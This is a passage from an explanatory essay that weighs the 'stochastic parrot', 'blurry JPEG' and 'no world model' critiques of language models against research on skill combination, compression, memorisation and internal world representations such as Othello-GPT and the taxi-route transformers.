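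The condition also seems too strict. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and difficulty is an obvious alternative cause, because numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. Most people would do worse on 87 times 43 than on 20 times 43, but that doesn't mean they can't multiply. The size of the gap also depends on the average score, since a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong has little room for one. The experiment shows that GPT-J multiplied less reliably when the numbers were rarer in its training data. That is a reason not to treat its overall score as a measure of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model was looking up answers.

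### How much models copy

Frequency is indirect evidence about where an answer comes from. In 2021, McCoy and colleagues took a more direct approach, using a set of measurements called RAVEN to compare the output of GPT-2 and some smaller models with their training text. The models' text was less novel than human writing in short sequences and small grammatical units, but as novel or more so in larger structures, such as the overall form of a sentence. The models sometimes copied at length, in some cases duplicating passages of more than 1,000 words. Their new text was usually grammatical, but it contradicted itself fairly often.

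So models do copy, but copying cannot be the general explanation, even for GPT-2. A defender of the stochastic parrot critique can accept this, because stitching fragments together also produces new sentences. Testing that idea requires looking at combinations.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theory by two of its co-authors, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal. In that theory, understanding a text means applying several basic skills together, and as a model's loss falls, it gets better at combinations it has never seen. The theory predicts that a tenfold increase in scale roughly doubles the number of skills a model can combine. The Skill-Mix test draws k skills at random from a list of N, along with one of T topics, and asks for a few sentences on that topic that use all k skills. There are T × C(N, k) possible prompts, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k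 skills from N.

In one prompt, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for three sentences about duelling that displayed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4's duellist said that his victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object falling, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. GPT-4 wrote four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check. The researchers tried six such questions themselves and averaged more than seven minutes on each.

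They used 101 skills and 100 topics. In the strictest version, they left out 17 skills that are common in web text and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. With the remaining 84 skills there are about 3.1 billion prompts with five skills. That sounds like too many for any training set to cover, but Yu and colleagues put the size of theirs at up to 50 billion sentences, so the count alone proves nothing. Their argument also needs the skills and topics to be rare. They estimate that an average skill occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of pieces of text and an average topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If these occur independently, the expected number of times that the training text contains a given combination is at most

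0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50 billion.

| Skills combined | Possible prompts | Expected occurrences of each combination, at most | GPT-4, full marks (standard version) | GPT-4, full marks (strictest version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 193 million | 4.7 | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 3.1 billion | 0.07 | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | 41 billion | 0.001 | 29% | 8% |

With four skills, GPT-4's training text could have contained every combination several times. With five, the text contained at most 7 per cent of the combinations, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12 per cent. At least two fifths of its successes were therefore on new combinations, even if it succeeded on every combination in the text. With six skills, almost all its successes were on new combinations. Yu and colleagues describe this as going beyond stochastic parrot behaviour, by which they mean correctly using combinations that were not in the training data.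 They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested, and most failed almost completely at three skills.

The five-skill result is fragile. GPT-4's training data are secret, and the estimates come from a public collection of web text. If the real data were even twice as large, or if the skills occurred together twice as often as chance predicts, the bound would exceed GPT-4's score. Skills of rhetoric and logic probably do cluster, for example in textbooks, and Yu and colleagues could check independence only for pairs of skills. The six-skill result has a much safer margin, a factor of about 80. But the strictest scores appear to come from the original 100 prompts after filtering, and only about a third of the six-skill prompts would contain no common skill, so the 8 per cent score would represent two or three good answers.

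Grading is the other weak point. GPT-4 marked its own work, and each score is based on the best of three attempts. Yu and colleagues noticed that models tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, strongly in the LLaMA family and less so in the GPT family. They checked samples by hand, but judging whether two sentences contain a statistical syllogism is partly subjective, and five human researchers who tried the marking disagreed with each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

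### Tracing answers to documents

Skill-Mix uses a probability calculation to argue that the training data probably lack a given combination of skills. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They gave two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones each. The mathematical questions were simple and covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million training documents by estimated influence on the model's answer.

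The exact way to measure influence is to remove a document, train the model again and see what changes. That would be impossibly expensive for 5 million documents, so they used an approximation:

influence of document x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(x) is the model's loss on the document, and the gradients ∇ describe how each changes with small changes to the parameters. The matrix H accounts for the curvature of the overall training loss. A document has high influence if learning from it makes the answer more probable. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

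For the 7-billion-parameter model, the 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions and about 7 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. A search of part of the sample did find documents containing answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents had little influence. The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method instead. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope, such as a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

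The results from Ruis and colleagues are good evidence against the idea that the models retrieve worked answers, at least for easy mathematics problems that they get right 80 per cent of the time or more. The main weakness is that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of the training data, so the models may rely on a few rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and they point out that the documents they found were clearly relevant. They left out the influence of fine-tuning, and they don't deny that models sometimes retrieve answers from contaminated training data.

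Later experiments address the question by controlling the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves specific reasoning skills, and that different algorithms help with different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models trained first on such abstract data then learned better from ordinary language, code and mathematics. These sequences contain no facts or sentences to reuse, so whatever the models carried over must have been more abstract than a phrase. Both experiments make it more plausible that models can learn procedures as well as text, though neither traces a chatbot's answers to its sources.

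### Remix and copy

In 2026 Bender replied to the objection that models produce new text by saying that their output is a remix and not a copy. This is consistent with the 2021 wording about stitching and with the RAVEN results. What the claim rules out depends on what counts as a piece. If the pieces are words, every English sentence is a remix. If they are long phrases, one can search for them in the training data, and most generated text will not qualify. If they are skills, every successful Skill-Mix answer is a remix by design, because Yu and colleagues chose skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing. If they are procedures, a model that calculates a new slope with a formula from its training data is remixing, and so is a student who uses a memorized formula in an exam.

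The 2021 description made a stronger claim than the word "remix" does, because it called the stitching haphazard. If models joined text haphazardly, they should rarely manage to combine five requested skills in four sensible sentences on a set topic. Calling the output a "remix" doesn't imply this, since a remix can be done with skill.

A critic could make the reply testable by saying that models can combine procedures from their training data but never produce one that the data lack. Researchers could look for exceptions by studying models with public training data, changing one rule in a familiar task, or asking models to prove new theorems. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a new procedure, because almost any proof uses some steps that mathematicians already know.

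## The blurred-copy claim and the reply that prediction is compression

A model can remix only what it has kept from its training text, and it has far too few parameters to keep everything. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) based his account of chatbots on this limit in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The essay, published in The New Yorker in February, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, compares ChatGPT to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail.

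### A photocopier that changed the numbers

Chiang begins with a German construction company that noticed in 2013 that its Xerox machine was altering floor plans. The original plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The copies were misleading because the wrong numbers were legible. To save space, the machine stored a single image for parts of the page that looked alike and printed it in each place. This is lossy compression, which allows only an approximate reconstruction of the original. Lossless compression, which zip files use, restores the original exactly.

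Ted Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like a program that saves the whole web on a server with one per cent of the space needed. Such a program could find statistical regularities in the text, throw away the exact wording and answer questions with the gist. On his account, hallucinations are compression artefacts. They look plausible, and readers can detect them only by checking the original. He adds that paraphrasing makes the chatbot seem to understand, because people assume that a student who rewords a passage has learned more than one who recites it.

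The blurred-copy analogy explains false statements better than the parrot metaphor does. If it holds, facts repeated on thousands of pages should survive and rare details should not. Other parts of the analogy fit less well. GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, although Chiang writes that one never gets an exact sequence back. He also describes ChatGPT's parody of the Declaration of Independence, about losing a sock in the dryer, as interpolation. He compares it to the way an image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours. But to write the parody, a program has to keep the sentence structure of one text and replace its subject, which averaging can't do.

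Chiang also presents the main argument against his own view. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for losslessly compressing one gigabyte of Wikipedia. The zip format compresses it to about 300 megabytes, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115. Hutter believes the greatest compression requires understanding the text. Chiang illustrates this with a file of a million worked sums. He writes that the best way to shrink it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program.

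He denies only that GPT-3 had got that far. Its accuracy fell to 10 per cent with five-digit numbers, although the web contains explanations of how to carry a 1. He accepts that most of its correct answers were not on the web, so he argues that the model had learned a superficial approximation of arithmetic, not that it had simply memorised answers. This claim concerns how far compression had gone by 2023, and it might not hold for a better model.

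### What a prediction costs in bits

The link between prediction and compression comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, because −log₂(1/8) is 3. An event of probability 0.8 takes 0.32 bits. A code can't use a fraction of a bit for a single event, but it can approach that average by encoding many events together.

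Arithmetic coding does this by turning a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 at every position. The coder assigns A the part of the line from 0 to 0.8, and B the rest. To encode AAA, it proceeds as follows:

1. The first A leaves the interval from 0 to 0.8.
2. The second A leaves the lowest 80 per cent of that, from 0 to 0.64.
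3. The third A leaves the interval from 0 to 0.512.

The coder then writes the shortest string of binary digits that identifies a region inside the final interval. The digit 0 stands for the lower half of the line, from 0 to 0.5, so AAA takes one bit. AAB ends in the narrower interval from 0.512 to 0.64 and takes four bits, 1001. The width of each interval is the product of the letters' probabilities, which makes the ideal lengths 0.97 bits for AAA and 2.97 bits for AAB. The coder exceeds the ideal by less than two bits for a message of any length. A program with the same model can decode the message by repeating the steps, and it recovers the text exactly.

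For a text of n tokens, the length is therefore almost exactly

bits = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over i from 1 to n.

This is the cross-entropy loss of pre-training, with logarithms to base 2 instead of base e. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that compression then depends almost entirely on how good the model's predictions are. For example, suppose a text of 1,000 letters repeats AAAAB 200 times. A model that gives each letter a probability of 0.5 needs 1,000 bits to encode it. A model that has learned how common the letters are, and gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, needs 722. A model that has learned the pattern, and gives the correct letter a probability of 0.99 each time, needs about 15.

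A compressor can also serve as a predictor if one treats the continuation it shortens most as the most probable. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used this method to generate text, images and sound with gzip, an ordinary file compressor.

A chatbot on its own is still lossy, since it can't reproduce most of its training text. But the same network with an arithmetic coder attached compresses any text losslessly, because the code records whatever the predictions missed. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a blog post published a week after Chiang's essay, describes what the network itself contains differently. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a manufacturer removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds randomness back. On this view,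 a model approximates the process that produced the documents instead of keeping a poor copy of each one. This explains new sentences better than the JPEG analogy does, but it doesn't establish how good the approximation is.

### Why a rule takes less space than a table

A model that has to predict many sums in limited space can lower its loss more efficiently by learning the procedure for addition than by storing the answers. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and, at 11 bits per answer, takes up about 1.4 megabytes. The school procedure of adding digits from the right and carrying takes a few lines of code, and the same lines work for ten-digit numbers, for which a table would need about 10²⁰ entries. If the model had only 50 sums to predict, storing the answers would work better.

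Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, takes this idea to its limit. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short loop prints AAAAB 200 times, whereas for most random strings no program is much shorter than the string itself. Ray Solomonoff used the same idea for prediction in 1964. His method combines every predictor q that a computer could run, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of program length ℓ(q):

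S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) q(x).

The sum is at least as large as any single term in it, and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

If a 10,000-bit program predicts English very well, Solomonoff's method will predict it almost as well, with a total prediction error at most 10,000 bits higher, however long the text. Kim explains in a blog post that the method assumes everything observed so far is the partial output of some program, and that shorter programs are more likely. Nobody can run the method, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string.

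### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied these ideas to language models in 2023. In March he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". He agreed that the models learn statistics, but argued that they can compress those statistics only by capturing the parts of the world that produce them, including people's thoughts and feelings. In a conversation at an NVIDIA conference that month, he said that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", as reported in NVIDIA's *AI Opener*.

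He gave a fuller argument in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* transcribes. Let X be a large body of raw text and Y the data for a task one cares about. A good compressor that receives both files can use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the compressed length of the two together should be no greater than the sum of their separate lengths:

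C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y).

The saving measures how much the two files have in common. This is one reason learning to predict web pages could help a model answer exam questions, even though nobody trained it on exams. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network amounts to a search over small programs, and that bigger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

Sutskever's experimental support came from a 2020 OpenAI model that predicted images pixel by pixel. As its predictions improved, its internal states became more useful for recognising what the images showed, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy on a standard set of small pictures. That is good evidence that a prediction task can teach something beyond the task itself. But Sutskever also said that the behaviour of GPT models can be explained without his theory, by the fact that they have learned which continuations are common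 on the internet. An audience member raised another difficulty, recorded in *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*: the order of the data affects what a neural network learns but not the data's Kolmogorov complexity.

### Images, speech and exam questions

Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, and gave the models 2,048 bytes at a time. One of the models, DeepMind's Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. The table shows the size of each compressed file as a percentage of the original.

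| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the compressor's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, used by 7zip | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
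| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla beat the specialised programs on images and speech. The paper's abstract gives even better figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning. Partway through an image, for example, the model can pick up that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. That is impressive for a text model, but it doesn't mean that Chinchilla has learned what a dog looks like. When they had it fill in the missing halves of pictures, the results were incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's.

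The last column adds the size of the compressor to the size of the compressed file. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so it is a very poor compressor for a single gigabyte. It would have to compress about 950 gigabytes of similar text to overtake LZMA2. The small transformer is better evidence that prediction can find real structure in text, because it beats LZMA2 even when its size is counted. Its training data included the first tenth of the Wikipedia file, but its 6.4 megabytes of parameters are too small to have stored that text.

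Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks. They compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode web pages, code and mathematical papers newer than the models' training data. Average scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas.

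The correlation between compression and benchmark scores makes it hard to maintain that next-token loss has nothing to do with ability. But it doesn't show which part of the compression matters, because developers with more data and computing power usually produce models that both compress and score better. The correlation was also considerably weaker when the text didn't match the benchmark, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages. They excluded one family of models from the mathematics results because it had probably seen some of the test questions. They tested only base models, on fairly short inputs, so the result doesn't cover reasoning models. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a logarithmic rather than linear relationship for programming, so equal savings in bits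 do not bring equal gains in score.

### How much a model can memorise

A model could reach a low loss by memorising text, since memorised text compresses extremely well. To measure how much models can memorise, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in compressing them must come from memorisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could therefore hold about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 random sequences of 64 tokens.

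At this rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 models did, that is about 0.002 bits per token. Chinchilla needed roughly 0.7 bits for each character of Wikipedia. Such a model therefore can't contain more than a tiny part of its training text word for word, and Chiang's hundred-to-one compression ratio was, if anything, too low. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the models that Morris and colleagues measured, which had at most 20 million parameters. It also gives only an average, so a model could still memorise many passages that are repeated across the web.

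Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text, after removing duplicates. With small datasets, the models memorised individual sequences. Once the information in the data exceeded their capacity, they memorised particular sequences less and began to predict new text better. One explanation they mention is that a model with no room left for separate items has to share information between them. With the largest datasets, the models completed training sequences no more often than unseen ones, so a correct completion was not evidence of memorisation.

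*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes a similar change in networks that memorise their training examples and, much later, suddenly generalise perfectly. Each network's estimated complexity rises while it memorises and falls once it generalises, as one would expect if a short rule replaced a long table.

Both results support the argument that limited space favours rules, but Morris and colleagues define "generalisation" broadly. They count information as memorised only if it helps the model compress a training text better than a reference model can, usually a larger one trained on much more text. Grammar, stock phrases and the capital of France all count as generalisation under this definition. A model could therefore move from memorising to generalising while learning only the most common patterns of English.

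### From a shorter file to understanding

The compression argument refutes the inference from "it only predicts the next word" to "it can't understand". If adding is the best way to predict the answers to sums, a system trained only to predict may learn to add. A critic who says that it hasn't must therefore point to something other than the training task. Defenders also need further evidence to conclude that a particular model has learned to add, because the argument shows only that it could.

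One reason is that a blurred version of a rule can achieve most of the compression that the exact rule would. Suppose each line of a file gives two random numbers below 1,000 and their sum. The two numbers take about 20 bits per line to encode, and knowledge of arithmetic cannot reduce that. The sum takes another 10.7 bits if a model ignores the two numbers. A model that works out every digit of the sum except the last, and guesses that one, needs only 3.3 bits. This is more than two thirds of the possible saving, although only one in ten of the model's answers is correct, the same accuracy Chiang cited for GPT-3 on five-digit numbers.

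Learning the last digit would still lower the loss, but only very slightly in ordinary training text. If lines of arithmetic made up one ten-thousandth of the total code length, going from blurred to perfect arithmetic would reduce that total by about 0.001 per cent. Most of the rest consists of names, spellings, formatting and choices between near-synonyms. A model can get much better at predicting these without reasoning any better, and it can learn to add perfectly with almost no visible change in its loss.

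The ideal compressor also has unlimited time. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation would be short, but no computer could finish running it. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a stored opening or a rule of thumb may work better for it than the shortest description of the game. Sutskever made a related point to Patel in 2023, saying that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to answer at once, but quite good when they could "think out loud". Different internal procedures can give equally good predictions, so researchers have to look inside a network to tell which one it uses, as some have done with a model trained on planetary orbits.

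Good compression of one kind of data also guarantees little about another. The small transformer in Delétang and colleagues' test shrank Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its size but more than doubled the size of the images and speech. If the pattern in the AAAAB example changed, the model that had learned it would need 6.6 bits for every surprising letter, while the model that had learned nothing would still need one bit per letter. In his Simons talk, Sutskever stressed that the standard mathematical guarantee for learning from labelled examples requires the test data to come from the same distribution as the training data. In November 2025 he told Patel that poor generalisation might help explain why models did better on tests than in practical use.

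### Chiang's condition for dropping the analogy

If a chatbot is a blurred copy, as Chiang argued, its text should be poor material for training another model, just as a JPEG gets worse when it is saved repeatedly. He wrote that the analogy would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input, and he suspected that this would require a major breakthrough.

Reinforcement learning has met part of this condition. In March 2023 Sutskever told Patel that AI already generated the data for this stage of training, and that human feedback was used to train the function that scored it. With verifiable rewards, a reasoning model gets better at mathematics by training on its own attempts. A checker scores the attempts, which adds information that the model's text did not contain. Chiang was thinking of one model's text as raw material for the next, and a photocopier can't sharpen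 a floor plan by copying its own copies. His analogy therefore fails for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It still describes fairly well how a chatbot without a search engine answers questions about the career of a minor politician.

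## The claim that models learn shortcuts and not a model of the world

A model with limited space may do better to learn rules than to store answers, but the rules can be crude. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspect that language models learn crude rules of this kind. In this version of the critique, a model has a great many local rules of thumb but no coherent world model, meaning an internal representation of how a domain works that it uses to produce its outputs.

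In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell starts with older systems, describing a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but it had learned a shortcut, treating a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy. In *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, Mitchell (2025) concludes that there is no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in large language models. Even for networks trained on a single game, she finds some evidence of a world model and some of "bags of heuristics".

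Marcus wrote that GPT-3's underlying problem was a lack of cognitive models of the world, in a passage quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He later argued in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* that language models cannot build such models and keep them up to date. One of his examples is a chess move that slid the opponent's pawn sideways across several squares. Quanta Magazine reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah, by contrast, thought it obvious that a large language model contains a small-scale model of reality.

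### Reading a state and changing it

An illegal chess move is evidence about a model's behaviour, but the claim that models use rules of thumb is about what happens inside them. To test it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact about the domain, such as where a piece stands, from the model's internal states, or activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researchers therefore change the activations until the probe predicts a different fact, let the model continue from there, and check whether the model's output changes to match.

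Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this claim with Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board in which a player traps lines of the opponent's discs and turns them over. They trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or that D6 was next to E6. The trained model, Othello-GPT, chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

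The researchers then tested whether the board state could be recovered from the model's activations. A linear probe, which can only weigh and add up activations, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer, misclassified 1.7 per cent on the trained network and about 26 per cent on an untrained one, so its accuracy did not come simply from the probe computing the board from traces of the moves.

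To change the board, they adjusted the activations x by repeated small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss if the correct answer is the altered board, and α is the size of the step. This is how training adjusts parameters, except that here the parameters stay fixed. Turning the disc on E6 from white to black, for example, changes which moves are legal. In 2,000 such cases, Li and colleagues compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed.

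| Altered board | Errors per case without the change | Errors per case with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable in any legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The unreachable boards are the most persuasive evidence because no training game could have contained them, so the model can't have stored answers for them. This refutes the strongest form of the claim, that training on next tokens produces no internal structure that affects the output. Othello-GPT is tiny and was trained only on Othello, but the claim is about what such training can do, so one counterexample is enough.

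A critic could still worry that the more powerful probe had found something convoluted. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. A linear probe can't compute this either-or condition from its parts, which explains why linear probes for black and white had failed. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar board features and that the board could be recovered with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

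### Good directions from a bad map

Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no model of the board.

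Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, using transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The "compression" score measures whether a model accepts the same continuations after both routes, and a model with the correct map would score 1. The researchers also forced some models off their chosen routes by replacing a proposed turn with a random legal one.

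Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later edited the same models' activations to move the taxi's represented position to an intersection next to its destination. They then checked whether the model took the correct turn from there. The last column gives the share of intersections for which it did so more than half the time.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Valid routes | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Compression | Intersections where the edit worked |
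|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 99% | 69% | 0.10 | 15% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.7 billion | 96% | 52% | 0.05 | 17% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 99% | 99% | 0.50 | 94% |

The model trained on shortest paths is a good example of what Mitchell and Marcus have in mind. It found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time, but scored only 69 per cent when there was a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly two thirds of routes would have no detour. The score therefore suggests that the model rarely recovered from even one.

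The results for the model trained on random walks are harder to interpret. It still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its choices. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of its routes, the map had impossible streets and needed flyovers. To test whether the model could have a correct map and just make occasional mistakes, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's own map was incoherent.

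Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside that model. When they edited the model's internal representation of its position, it made the correct turn in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted random intersections. They could also predict the next intersection from the activations for 89 per cent of legal turns. Most of the model's errors occurred because its representation of its position became inaccurate. It represents more than 4,500 intersections mostly within a space of 244 dimensions, where at most 244 directions can be at right angles to each other, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but illegal at the taxi's actual position.

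This also explains why Vafa and colleagues' check with random errors was misleading. The model's errors clustered late in routes that were still far from the destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in training but 5.4 per cent in a test similar to the one used to reconstruct the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with frequent adversarial detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so losing track of position does not explain all of the model's failures.

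Both sides can therefore cite a taxi model as evidence, and the training data seem to matter most. Random walks include many wrong turns and recoveries, while a shortest path never shows what to do after a mistake. But the random-walk model was also larger than the shortest-path model and trained on almost 40 times as many tokens, which could also explain the difference. The model trained with simulated traffic is a more informative comparison. It was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path model, but did no better than the latter. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that making the network deeper helped substantially, and proposed training it to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found that a model trained this way represented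 the streets better than a comparable model trained only on next tokens.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned anything it can use for other problems in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it further on some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the remaining forces.

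Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions of the force. For five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so the researchers gave the model two correct force values from each test orbit. A simpler program recovered Newton's law from the same kind of data, but it received the true positions, velocities and masses and didn't have to work them out from a list of coordinates.

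The same study found a similar limitation in Othello models. Vafa and colleagues attached arbitrary labels to boards, trained each model on 100 examples, and tested whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 after training on Othello and 0.71 without it. It also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. The experiments on Othello-GPT show that a model uses the board to choose legal moves. These results are consistent with that, but they suggest that the model may not use the board for anything else.

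In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result partly to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the model started training with no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 were neighbours. A linear probe recovered positions from the trained tokens with an R² of only 0.86, which is poor for a model that needs to calculate distances.

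Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on continuous coordinates instead. Models that received 100 past positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force less well, at about 0.9. This resembles Kepler's approach, which describes an orbit's shape without explaining it. Models that received only the last two positions did the reverse, with an R² of about 0.999 for force. Newton's laws need no more than two positions, because over a short time Δt

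r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) Δt² / |r(t)|³,

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun, |r| is its distance, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass.

The Keplerian models also predicted better over long periods, so training to predict would not have favoured Newtonian ones. An ellipse is hardly a loose collection of rules of thumb, although it would not help predict what happens when another star passes by. The reply has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues probed the activations without changing them, so they showed that the force was present but not that the models used it. They also found the ellipses in their own models, so it is still unclear what the original model had learned.

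### How language models add and rhyme

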